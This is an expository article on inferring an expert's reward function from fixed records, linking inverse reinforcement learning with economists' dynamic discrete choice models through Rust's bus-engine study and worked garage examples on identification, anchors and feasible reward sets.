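# Inferring an expert's reward function from recorded behaviour when experiments are not possible

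## What it means to infer a reward from recorded decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring someone's goals from a record of their decisions. The goals are expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the decision-maker values taking that action there. Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice (DDC), using models in which someone who looks ahead repeatedly chooses among a few actions. The person or system that made the decisions is called the "expert", whether or not the decisions are good. In many applications the record is fixed, and researchers cannot experiment by changing the expert's circumstances or keep asking the expert questions.

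A well-known record of this kind comes from Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, for every bus, he either kept the engine going with ordinary maintenance or replaced it with a rebuilt one. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) used ten years of these decisions to estimate what Zurcher was trying to minimise.

The decisions can be described without mentioning goals, in a table that shows, for buses with a given mileage since the last new engine, the share whose engine Zurcher replaced that month. Such a table is good enough to forecast next month's replacements in the same garage, but it doesn't explain why Zurcher replaced the engines of his newer buses some 57,600 miles earlier, on average, than those of his 1975 buses, although a replacement cost about 25 per cent more on the newer ones. Rust found an explanation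 in the reward function he estimated. Zurcher acted as if the monthly running costs of the newer buses rose by about 3.75 dollars for every 5,000 miles, against 1.70 dollars for the 1975 buses. Rust had no direct figures for these costs, which include the goodwill that a company loses when a bus breaks down with passengers on board, so he inferred them from the timing of the replacements.

### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

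The state s describes the expert's situation at the moment of choice. In Rust's model it is the mileage since the last engine replacement. The action a is what the expert does, here keeping or replacing the engine. The transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) are the chances of each next state s′ given the current state and action. A bus with a kept engine adds a random number of miles by next month, and a bus with a new engine starts again from zero. The reward r(s,a) for keeping is minus the running cost at that mileage, and the reward for replacing is minus the sum of the replacement price and a new engine's running cost. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward one period later. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The table of replacement shares is an estimate of Zurcher's policy.

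An expert who looks ahead cares about more than the immediate reward. The state value V(s) is the total discounted reward that the expert can expect from state s onwards when choosing as well as possible, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) }

The first term in the braces is the reward now. The second is the value of each possible next state, weighted by its probability, summed and discounted by one period. Together they make up the choice value Q(s,a), which is the value of taking action a now and choosing well afterwards. Although V appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution, and Rawat and Rust (2026) explain why in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two fields. If two different guesses for V are put into the right-hand side, the gap between the results is at most β times the gap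 between the guesses. Since β is below 1, repeated substitution converges to the same V from any starting guess.

Ordinary reinforcement learning and operations research start from a reward function and look for the best policy. Rust remarked in a footnote that he was solving the "inverse" problem of inferring the objective from states and decisions.

### Two routes to the softmax rule

The solution to the Bellman equation generally picks a single best action in each state, so an expert who followed it would replace every engine at the same mileage. Zurcher replaced engines at mileages ranging from 82,400 to 387,300. In the simplest example of the problem, from Shum's *Lecture notes* on the bus model, two buses are at 20,000 miles and Zurcher replaces the engine in only one of them. The model as it stands gives that pair of events a probability of zero.

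A common fix is to add an error term to the predicted action. Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because the researcher assumes first that the expert optimises and then that he deviates from the optimum at random. The randomness has to be part of the decision problem itself, and the two fields introduce it in different places.

In DDC the expert sees something that the observer does not. Zurcher, for example, presumably knew more about a bus than its odometer reading. The model therefore gives each action an extra payoff ε(a) each month, called a preference shock, which the expert sees before choosing but the observer never sees. The expert takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). Suppose that the shocks are independent across actions and months and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail, which economists also call type I extreme value) with scale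 1 and mean zero. The probability that a shock falls below x is then exp(−exp(−(x + γ))), where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

The convenience of this curve shows when one asks for the best of several options. The probability that every Q(s,a) + ε(a) lies below x is the product of the separate probabilities, and multiplying these double exponentials simply adds their inner terms:

exp( −exp(−(x + γ)) · Σₐ exp Q(s,a) )

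This is the same Gumbel curve, shifted to the right by log Σₐ exp Q(s,a). The shift is also its mean, which is what the state is worth to the expert before the shocks arrive:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

To find how often the expert takes action a, take the density of Q(s,a) + ε(a) at x, multiply it by the probability that every other action's total lies below x, and integrate over all x. The result is the softmax choice rule:

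π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σₐ′ exp Q(s,a′)

Each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its choice value. Putting the new V(s) into the definition of the choice value gives the "soft" Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) log Σₐ′ exp Q(s′,a′)

The smooth log-sum replaces the maximum. Economists know the softmax rule as Daniel McFadden's multinomial logit, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) equates Q with the "choice-specific value function" and the log-sum with the "inclusive value". When β = 0, the model reduces to McFadden's original model, in which decision-makers do not look ahead.

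Rust estimated that, for the 1975 buses, the chance of engine replacement levelled off near 7 per cent a month at very high mileages. By the softmax rule, the choice value of keeping the engine then exceeds that of replacing it by log(0.93/0.07), or about 2.6, measured in units of the shocks' scale. Choices alone cannot separate that scale from the scale of the reward, because doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that both fields therefore set the scale of the shocks to 1 by convention. Rust could convert the units to dollars because he knew what replacements actually cost. He estimated the cost of replacing an engine on these buses at about 10.1 units, and the actual average was 7,513 dollars, so one unit is worth about 750 dollars and the gap of 2.6 about 1,900.

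The machine-learning route has no hidden shocks. The expert chooses a policy and receives, on top of the reward, a bonus for keeping the policy random. The bonus is the entropy of the policy,

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) gives this bonus a weight of 1, the counterpart of a shock scale of 1. In each state the expert then chooses the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + H(s). Setting the derivative for each action to zero, with a multiplier η to keep the probabilities summing to one, yields

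Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) − 1 − η = 0

so that π(a|s) is proportional to exp Q(s,a). That is the softmax rule again. Substituting it back into the objective gives a maximum of log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), the same V(s) as before, and with it the same soft Bellman equation.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a DDC model with mean-zero shocks of scale 1 and an IRL model with an entropy weight of 1 produce the same choice values, policy and distribution of recorded histories if they share a reward function and discount factor. (A non-zero average shock would shift all the choice values by a constant and leave the policy unchanged.) The two models match because the average shock of an action, counting only the occasions when the expert takes it, equals −log π(a|s). An action with a probability of 7 per cent has an average shock of about 2.7 on those occasions, because only an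 unusually large shock could have made it the best choice. Averaging these values over all the actions, weighted by their probabilities, gives the policy's entropy. The entropy term that represents a taste for randomness in the IRL model therefore equals the average hidden payoff that the expert in the DDC model gets by choosing after seeing the shocks.

The interpretations still differ. In the DDC model, the expert never randomises, and choices look random only because the observer lacks some of the information behind them. In the entropy version, the expert prefers a mixed policy. Rawat and Rust find this odd as economics, since it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention one possible defence, in which entropy represents the cost of gathering information about the options, but the published argument covers only a single choice, not a sequence.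 A more modest reading, which goes back to work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues in 2010, treats entropy as the modeller's tool rather than something the expert cares about. Among all policies that reproduce certain averages in the expert's record, the modeller chooses the most random one, so as to assume no more than the data require. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

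Kang points out that no offline data on states, actions and next states could distinguish the shock model from the entropy model. The choice between them therefore doesn't matter for predicting behaviour, but it probably does matter for judging how well off the expert is. The log-sum includes benefits that the expert enjoys if the shocks are real payoffs, but if the randomness is only a modelling device, it includes an amount that nobody receives.

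The equivalence does not extend to every method that uses a softmax. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, applies the softmax to choice values from the ordinary Bellman equation, which uses a maximum. It therefore treats departures from the best action as mistakes that the expert does not allow for when planning. The shock model also rests on strong assumptions, chosen largely for ease of computation. Rust tested the assumption that this month's shock is unrelated to last month's once mileage is known. He did not reject it for the 1975 buses, but he did for the newer buses and for the pooled sample, possibly because individual buses differ in lasting ways.

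### Why a reward and not only an imitation

Imitation learning copies the expert's policy without inferring a reward. It needs fewer assumptions, because an algorithm can learn from enough examples which action goes with which state, without assuming that the actions are optimal or that the expert has goals. It may be enough when the aim is to reproduce the same behaviour in the same environment.

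A reward function becomes useful when conditions differ from those in the records. Rust drew two curves for how many engines Zurcher would replace each year at different prices, one from a model of a forward-looking Zurcher (β = 0.9999) and one from a model of a Zurcher who ignores the future (β = 0). The curves cross at the price Zurcher actually paid for parts, 4,343 dollars, and diverge at other prices, where the short-sighted Zurcher reacts much more strongly to price. Engine prices had hardly moved in ten years, so a regression of replacements on prices would have had only a small cluster of points around the crossing and could not have shown how replacements would change at other prices. Estimating a reward function provides more information because it also uses the pattern of replacements across mileages. How much more is open to argument. Rust could reject the short-sighted model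 on the pooled data, but for the 1975 buses, on which he based the two curves, the test just misses the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.053).

Another reason to infer a reward is to measure welfare. A policy describes what people do but does not show what they would gain or lose from a change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation over time. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other taxes. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Even an exact imitation of car buyers could not have supported the claim that most citizens would be better off. The accuracy of the simulated gains depends on how accurately the preferences were estimated.

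Machine learning researchers took up the problem for other reasons. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) derived three algorithms and proposed two uses: finding out what reward a natural system such as an animal is maximising, and acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert. Pieter Abbeel and Ng developed the second use in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), which gives driving as an example of a task that people can do but whose trade-offs they find hard to write down. Ng and Russell preferred the reward to the policy, arguing that it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

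An inferred reward may not transfer to new environments, because different reward functions can produce identical behaviour in the recorded environment and different behaviour elsewhere. Rawat and Rust describe a self-driving car whose designers infer a reward from city traffic without separating the drivers' preferences from how city traffic moves. The car may drive well in the city but badly in the country, which is the same failure people expect of imitation. An inferred reward therefore improves on a copied policy only if it is correct or nearly so.

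### When nobody can intervene

The obvious way to find out is to run an intervention, which means changing the expert's environment or asking the expert a question. At the Madison depot, a researcher could have doubled the price of a rebuilt engine for a year, moved half the fleet to harder routes, or described imaginary buses to Zurcher and asked what he would do with each. Rawat and Rust call the ability to run such experiments a "luxury".

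In medicine, experiments can harm patients. Kang gives the example of a researcher who wants to know how physicians weigh a treatment's risks against its benefits. Withholding treatments from some patients or changing their condition would be informative, but no one may do that to sick people just to estimate a reward function. Letting an algorithm learn by trial and error at the bedside could also harm patients, because its early decisions will be poor. In other fields, experiments are too expensive. A government is unlikely to move a national car tax up and down to help economists estimate preferences, and part of the appeal of a structural model (one that represents preferences explicitly) is that it can test a policy on a computer first. Experiments are also impossible when the decisions are in the past. Zurcher's record runs from December 1974 to May 1985, and no one can rerun those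 months with different prices. Even a willing expert has limited patience, and a method that learns by asking questions may need answers about thousands of situations.

Few buses in the record had gone beyond 300,000 miles, and models with very different predictions for old engines fitted the 8,156 monthly observations about equally well. So Rust showed Zurcher the competing curves for the chance of replacement and asked which best represented his own behaviour. Zurcher chose the ones that flatten out at 7 or 8 per cent, and Rust dropped the model in which the chance rises sharply. This decision relied on Zurcher's insight into his own habits.

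A fixed record also has advantages. Rust noted that subjects in laboratory studies of choice often have little at stake and little time to learn, while Zurcher had over 20 years of experience and a job to keep. However, the researcher cannot choose which data to collect. In Kang's formulation, offline data are a list of states, actions and next states. The list omits the rewards and covers only the situations that the expert's own policy led to.

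Without experiments, how far to trust a reward function inferred from such a record depends on three questions. The first is whether unlimited data of the same kind would identify a single reward function and, if not, what assumptions would allow a choice among those that remain. The second is whether a computer can find the reward function in reasonable time, when each candidate may require solving the expert's whole decision problem again and the state includes much more than one odometer reading. The third is whether the expert behaves as the inferred reward predicts when conditions change.

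## Mathematical proofs about what recorded choices identify

If a record were so long that sampling error vanished, researchers would know the policy π(a|s) exactly, along with the transition probabilities of every action the expert takes. The reward function is identified if it is the only one that could have produced this record. For now, we assume that the expert follows the softmax choice rule, takes every action at least occasionally, and has a discount factor that the researchers know. Even under these favourable conditions, more than one reward function could have produced the record. But the mathematics shows exactly what information the record lacks, and so what researchers have to add.

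### Choices reveal differences in value

For two actions in the same state, taking logs of the softmax probabilities and subtracting removes everything that they have in common:

log π(a|s) − log π(a′|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

A garage much simpler than Harold Zurcher's illustrates the extent of this. An engine is either new or worn. If the manager keeps it, she has a worn engine next month, and if she replaces it, she has a new one. Her discount factor is 0.9. In the record, she replaces 10 per cent of new engines and 50 per cent of worn ones.

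For a new engine the log ratio is log(0.9/0.1), so keeping is worth about 2.20 more than replacing, in units of the shocks' scale. For a worn engine the log ratio is zero, so the two actions are worth the same. The record identifies only these differences between her choice values, because she would still replace half of the worn engines if both values for a worn engine were 100 higher.

The garage has four unknown rewards, one for each action in each state, but the policy contains only two free numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. With more states and actions, the policy still has one fewer free number than there are rewards in each state. Recording more months makes the known probabilities more precise but does not supply the missing numbers.

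### The family of rewards that fit equally well

Take the true reward r and any function h that assigns a number to each state. The reward

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where the expectation is over the next state after taking a in s, leads to exactly the same policy. To check this, guess that the new choice values are Q(s,a) − h(s). The log-sum over actions then falls by h(s) as well, so the state value becomes V(s) − h(s). Putting this into the soft Bellman equation gives

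r(s,a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s) + β E[V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s,a) − h(s)

The h(s′) terms cancel, so the guessed choice values satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Since that equation has only one solution, they are the correct values. The value of every action in state s has fallen by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities do not change.

The added terms don't change which decisions are best, because they cancel from one month to the next. Let h be 2 for a worn engine and 0 for a new one. If a manager's engine will be worn next month, the terms add 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to her reward now and subtract 2 next month. She discounts next month by 0.9, so the subtraction is worth 1.8 now and cancels the addition, whatever she plans to do afterwards. Over her whole future, the terms change her discounted total only by −h of the state she starts in, which no decision can alter.

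No reward outside this family fits. Under the softmax rule, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). If two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy, then Q₁ − V₁ = Q₂ − V₂ for every action, so the gap between Q₁ and Q₂ depends only on the state. Call it d(s), which is also the gap between V₁ and V₂. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = d(s) − β E[d(s′)],

which is the same family with h = −d. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) with this result for DDC models and Cao and colleagues (2021) with the version for entropy-based IRL. In machine learning the transformation is called potential-based reward shaping, after work by Andrew Ng and colleagues in 1999.

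If h is the expert's own state value V, the formula gives r + βE[V(s′)] − V(s), which equals Q(s,a) − V(s), or log π(a|s). Researchers can therefore always "estimate" a reward in this family by taking the logarithm of the policy, which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. It fits the record perfectly and is optimal in the model's own terms, but it equals the true reward only by coincidence.

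An expert whose reward is the log policy also has no reason to plan ahead. The exponentials of the log policy are the action probabilities, which add up to one, so the log-sum is zero in every state. Lars van der Laan and colleagues use this in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* to show that the log policy solves the soft Bellman equation with a continuation value of zero. This holds for any transition probabilities, so the expert would value every state equally and behave the same in every environment. Predicting with the log policy therefore only copies the old policy, which the reward function was meant to improve on.

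### Solving for the reward with an anchor action

Researchers need one more number per state to choose one reward function from the family. Economists usually get it from an anchor action a_s, whose reward g(s) they assume is known. The calculation starts with the log ratios, a step that Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller (1993) introduced. Magnac and Thesmar proved that the calculation gives a unique reward.

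Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) for every action, the anchor satisfies

Q(s,a_s) = V(s) + log π(a_s|s)

Its choice value must also equal its known reward plus the discounted future:

Q(s,a_s) = g(s) + β E[V(s′) | s,a_s]

Setting the two expressions equal gives an equation for V alone:

V(s) = g(s) − log π(a_s|s) + β E[V(s′) | s,a_s]

This equation no longer contains the unknown rewards. With finitely many states, it is a set of linear equations, one per state, and has exactly one solution because β is below 1. The term −log π(a_s|s) measures how much the expert gains from having alternatives to the anchor. It is large when the expert rarely takes the anchor, because the alternatives must then be good.

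Once V is known, Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) gives every other choice value, and

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β E[V(s′) | s,a]

gives every other reward.

In the garage, let replacement be the anchor and give it a reward of 0 in both states. Replacing always leads to a new engine, so

V(new) = −log 0.1 + 0.9 V(new), which gives V(new) ≈ 23.03

V(worn) = −log 0.5 + 0.9 V(new) ≈ 21.42

Keeping always leads to a worn engine, so

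r(new, keep) = 23.03 + log 0.9 − 0.9 × 21.42 ≈ 3.65

r(worn, keep) = 21.42 + log 0.5 − 0.9 × 21.42 ≈ 1.45

This is the flat-price reward, under which replacing is worth the same whatever the state of the old engine. But the supplier of rebuilt engines might give a credit for old engines in good condition, so that replacing is still worth 0 when the old engine is new but −2 when it is worn. The same equations then leave V(new) at 23.03 and lower V(worn) to 19.42, and keeping is worth about 5.45 for a new engine and 1.25 for a worn one. This trade-in reward is the flat-price reward plus the loan described above, and it reproduces the replacement probabilities of 10 and 50 per cent exactly.

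Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor. They choose a reference policy ν(a|s) and assume that researchers know the average reward under it in each state:

Σₐ ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

An anchor action is the special case in which ν always takes that action. If ν takes all actions equally often and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero. The solution treats log π − g as if it were an observed reward and works out what the reference policy would earn from it:

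q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + β E[ Σₐ′ ν(a′|s′) q(s′,a′) ]

r(s,a) = g(s) + q(s,a) − Σₐ′ ν(a′|s) q(s,a′)

For the garage, the sum-to-zero version gives rewards of 1.33 for keeping a new engine and −1.33 for replacing it. The corresponding rewards for a worn engine are 0.23 and −0.23. The general form is useful when a separate dataset records actual rewards for actions drawn from ν. In that case g is the average of those rewards in each state, and the reward for any single action doesn't have to be known in advance.

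### Why the choice of anchor matters

All these rewards fit the records from the garage equally well, but they imply different choices if the engines improve. Suppose a new engine now stays new half the time if the manager keeps it, and everything else, including her reward, remains the same.

Her new policy depends on how much more a new engine is worth to her than a worn one, D = V(new) − V(worn). With the flat-price reward, keeping a new engine beats replacing it by 3.65 − 0.45D, because keeping now leads to a worn engine only half the time. Keeping a worn engine beats replacing it by 1.45 − 0.9D. Subtracting the soft Bellman equations for the two states gives

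D = log(1 + exp(3.65 − 0.45D)) − log(1 + exp(1.45 − 0.9D))

The solution is D ≈ 2.26. Keeping a worn engine is worth about 0.58 less than replacing it, so under the softmax rule she would replace about 64 per cent of worn engines. The same calculation with the trade-in reward gives D ≈ 4.99 and a replacement rate of about 78 per cent. The predicted response is bigger with the trade-in reward because that reward makes each month with a new engine more valuable, and new engines now last longer.

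| Reward that fits the record | Keep new | Replace new | Keep worn | Replace worn | Predicted replacement of worn engines after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log policy | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 50% |
| Sum to zero | 1.33 | −1.33 | 0.23 | −0.23 | 55% |
| Flat price | 3.65 | 0 | 1.45 | 0 | 64% |
| Trade-in | 5.45 | 0 | 1.25 | −2 | 78% |

The range of predictions could be much wider. If the value of replacing a new engine stays at 0 and the assumed value of replacing a worn one rises from very negative to very positive, the prediction falls from nearly 100 per cent to nearly 0. Every one of these assumed values fits the record perfectly.

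Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it rules out no pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang's description is accurate as long as the reward is used only to summarise the recorded choices. When the reward is used to predict behaviour under new dynamics, the anchor becomes a factual assumption about what replacement costs in each state. If that assumption is wrong, the predictions will be wrong too, and no test of fit can detect the error.

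Some anchors are easier to defend than others. A garage can look up the price of an engine and the terms of a trade-in. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. The researchers set the reward for leaving to zero, and because a reader who leaves makes no further choices, the future value after leaving is also zero. Such an action is harder to name for a physician, because the consequences of withholding treatment differ from patient to patient.

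Researchers can also restrict the form of the reward. If it depends on a few parameters, fewer than the free numbers in the policy, the record may determine them without an anchor. Rust relied on this when he made running costs a simple function of mileage. A more drastic restriction, on which some adversarial IRL methods depend, lets the reward vary with the state but not with the action. Unlike an anchor, it can conflict with the data. In the garage, keeping leads to a worn engine and replacing to a new one from either state, so a manager who cared only about the state would weigh the same two futures every month. She would replace new and worn engines equally often, which the recorded 10 and 50 per cent contradict. (A record of the same expert under sufficiently different dynamics could also narrow the family, when one exists.)

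### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

Some questions have the same answer for every reward in the family, so researchers can answer them without an anchor. Van der Laan and colleagues prove this for comparisons between policies in the recorded environment. Shaping the reward changes the total value of every policy by the same amount, −h of the starting state, so the difference in value between any two policies does not change.

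A manager who starts with a worn engine can either replace every worn engine and keep every new one, or never replace anything. Leaving out the shocks, these two policies are worth about 17.3 and 14.5 under the flat-price reward, 15.3 and 12.5 under the trade-in reward, and −4.1 and −6.9 when the log policy is used as the reward. The levels are not meaningful by themselves, but regular replacement is better by about 2.8 in all three cases. For this comparison, the log policy is a trivial estimate that works as well as the true reward, so it is a convenient substitute when the true reward is unknown.

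The same paper shows that researchers can predict what an expert will do when an option disappears. If the company forbids the manager to replace new engines, all four rewards in the table predict that she will replace about 48 per cent of worn engines instead of 50, because a new engine is slightly less attractive when she can't replace it early. The result also applies when a hospital removes one drug from its list of treatments, provided that the patients' conditions respond to the remaining drugs as before.

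The algebra extends to known additions to the reward. If the company pays the manager a bonus worth 1 unit for each replacement, every reward in the family rises by the same amount for the same action, and the differences between them remain pure shaping terms. They all predict that she replaces about 67 per cent of worn engines and 18 per cent of new ones. (Expressing a bonus in these units requires a price from outside the choices, as in Rust's conversion to dollars.)

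The effect of a percentage change, by contrast, depends on the level of the reward, which the record doesn't contain. If the cost of replacing worn engines is halved, the replacement rate stays at 50 per cent under the flat-price reward, because the cost is already zero. Under the trade-in reward, the change saves the manager 1 unit per worn engine, and the rate rises to about 65 per cent. The record is therefore more useful to a government that wants to know the effect of cutting a tax by 500 dollars than to one that wants to know the effect of cutting all the costs of car ownership by a tenth.

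Predictions about the effects of changing the transition probabilities generally depend on the identifying assumption, as the example of the better engines showed. The same is true of changes in the discount factor. Adjustments to the reward function that cancel out under the original probabilities and discount factor no longer cancel when either changes. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues (2021) for the broader conclusion that predicted behaviour and welfare can be sensitive to the identifying assumption, while important classes of counterfactual are robust to it.

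### What researchers assume about discounting

So far the discount factor has been known. The record alone does not supply it either. With the flat-price anchor, the gap between V(new) and V(worn) is log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 1.61 for any β, and the rewards work out as

r(new, keep) ≈ 2.20 + 1.61β

r(worn, keep) ≈ 1.61β

A manager with β = 0.9 and rewards of 3.65 and 1.45 therefore makes the same choices as a manager who ignores the future and has rewards of 2.20 and 0. If engines became more durable, the second manager would still replace 50 per cent of worn engines, but the first would increase to 64 per cent.

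Rust could test a forward-looking model of Zurcher against a short-sighted one because he had restricted how running costs vary with mileage. If he had let running cost take any value at each mileage, the short-sighted model would have fitted the record just as well.

Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor, β, as known because identifying it takes further assumptions or other information. Rawat and Rust report that Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord (2020) proved that it can be identified under certain restrictions on the reward, if the expert also has rational expectations, meaning that the expert's beliefs about what happens next match the true probabilities. In the garage example, the accounts could supply a restriction. If they showed that keeping a worn engine was worth 1.45 more than replacing it in the current month, β would have to be 0.9. If the figure were 0.80, β would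 be about 0.5. These values would be wrong if the accounts were wrong or the manager had mistaken beliefs about engine wear.

### Finite records and exactly optimal experts

Real records are short, and logarithms magnify errors in small probabilities. With 225 observations of new engines, an estimated replacement rate of 10 per cent has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The flat-price reward for keeping a new engine would be about 4.1 instead of 3.65 if the true rate were 8 per cent, and about 3.3 if it were 12 per cent. If the manager replaced no new engines during the record, the estimated probability would be zero and its logarithm would be minus infinity.

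Much of IRL theory instead assumes an expert who always takes the best action, which leaves no odds to take logarithms of. Suppose that the garage manager keeps every new engine and replaces every worn one. Even if the reward for replacing is known to be 0, the record is consistent with any reward of at least 0 for keeping a new engine and any reward of at most 9/19 (about 0.47) times that for keeping a worn one. Rewards of 1 and −50 satisfy these conditions, as do 0 and 0. How often the softmax expert departs from the best action indicates the strength of her preferences, but this measurement depends on the assumed distribution of the shocks, so the precision of the softmax solution comes partly from the model.

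Researchers who assume an exactly optimal expert therefore often look for the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal, rather than trying to pick one reward. Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues recast IRL in these terms in 2021. Their definition requires the expert's action to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches. That suits researchers who can place the expert in any situation and watch, but a fixed record does not show what the expert would do in states that never came up.

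Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, changed the definition of the set of compatible rewards to suit fixed records. They require only that the expert's policy earns the highest possible total reward from where the expert starts. In states that the expert reaches, the expert's action must be at least as good as any other, whatever the expert would do in states it never reaches. The new set is larger because the definition drops requirements about states that do not affect the total. A machine that plans with a reward from this set may act differently from the expert in unvisited states, but it will not reach them from the same starting point.

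Poor coverage can also leave researchers unable to judge whether the expert's action was the best, because they must know where the alternatives lead. If nobody in the record tried an alternative, its transition probabilities are unknown, and more data from the same source will not reveal them. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the feasible set then cannot be learned, even under the new definition. They replace it with two sets that can be learned. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every set of transition probabilities consistent with the record, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them, and no tighter pair can be learned from the same kind of data.

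A two-month version of the garage example illustrates the distinction. The manager starts with a worn engine, replaces it, and keeps the new engine in the second month, so the record doesn't show what happens to a worn engine that she keeps. Suppose the candidate reward is 3 for keeping a new engine, 1 for keeping a worn engine and 0 for any replacement, without discounting. Her choices earn 0 + 3 = 3. If a kept worn engine stays worn, keeping it both months earns 1 + 1 = 2, and she was right to replace it. If a kept worn engine becomes new, keeping it both months earns 1 + 3 = 4, and she made a mistake. Basic knowledge of engines rules out the second case, but the record alone does not, so the candidate is in the outer set but not the inner one. If the reward for keeping a worn engine is −1 instead, keeping it first earns at most −1 + 3 = 2, so the reward is in the inner set whatever happens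 to worn engines.

Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms for estimating these sets. The more cautious one, PIRLO, uses pessimism, which means it allows for the worst transition probabilities that are plausible given the limited data. With high probability, it returns one set that lies inside the true feasible set and another that contains it. The number of recorded histories it needs and the time it takes to check whether a reward belongs to a set both grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem and the desired accuracy. The simpler algorithm, IRLO, needs less data but lacks the guarantee about inner and outer sets.

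The guarantee assumes finitely many states and actions, histories of a fixed length, and an expert who is deterministic and exactly optimal. It uses two datasets, one from the expert and one from a policy that may explore more widely. In every state the expert reaches, this second policy must have some chance of taking the expert's action. Lazzati and colleagues say that this last assumption simplifies the proofs but is not strictly necessary. They also prove a negative result for records that contain only a deterministic expert's behaviour, which is the usual situation when nobody can intervene.

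Even where the guarantee holds, the algorithms do not show which of the rewards consistent with the record is the expert's. Lazzati and colleagues point out that anyone who sees the expert's actions can always construct at least one reward that makes the expert optimal, by giving 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others. That reward is in the inner set, but like the log policy it only restates what the expert did. The algorithms can confirm that a proposed reward is consistent with the record, which is useful for checking a reward that someone has written by hand.

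### Averaging over the feasible set

A machine in a new environment can't act on a whole set of rewards at once. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing ways of choosing how to act into three groups. Many methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set, which may not be the right one. Others plan for the worst case over the set, which can lead to overcautious behaviour and is generally hard to compute. The third group, which Lazzati and Metelli prefer, minimises the average loss over the set.

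A policy's expected total reward is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy collects them, so its average over a set of reward functions equals its total under the average reward function. A planner therefore needs only the average reward function, called the centroid of the set.

The feasible set is infinitely large, so it has no average until someone bounds it. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a natural choice of bounds can favour some kinds of expert before anyone has looked at the data. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and all such rewards are treated as equally likely, then in some environments one policy is optimal for a larger share of these rewards than another. They instead bound the value of each state and the gap between each action's choice value and the state value. With these bounds, every policy they consider corresponds to an equal volume of rewards in the recorded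 environment, but the volumes may not be equal in a different environment.

For an exactly optimal expert, the centroid is then, after rescaling, 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. For a softmax expert, it is log π(a|s), which is again the trivial estimate. This is because every reward that fits the record equals log π(a|s) + V(s) − βE[V(s′)] for some state value V. The bounds on V are symmetric around zero, so they allow −V whenever they allow V. The V terms therefore cancel in the average, leaving log π(a|s), which the record determines. For a Bayesian IRL expert, who applies the softmax to ordinary choice values, the centroid is the log of each action's probability divided by that of the most likely action. The softmax and Bayesian IRL formulas require the expert to visit every state.

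Averaging therefore adds no information about the expert's goals. It gives a rule for acting without that information, and the rule is close to imitation. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this in a grid of 100 cells, where the new environment reverses the arrow actions, so that "left" moves right. A machine that plans with the centroid tries to repeat the expert's actions in the cells the expert visited. If the expert had been heading for a particular cell, it would make sense to press the opposite arrow, but the machine can't work this out from a reward built only from recorded actions.

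The planner also maximises the centroid without any shocks, so its behaviour doesn't predict the expert's. In the garage with more durable engines, it would keep every new engine and replace every worn one. That may be a reasonable policy for a machine that takes over from the manager. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, in the original garage, a policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the expert's true reward if the assumed model of how the expert chooses is correct. The proof doesn't carry over to new dynamics, where a different policy could be optimal for the true reward.

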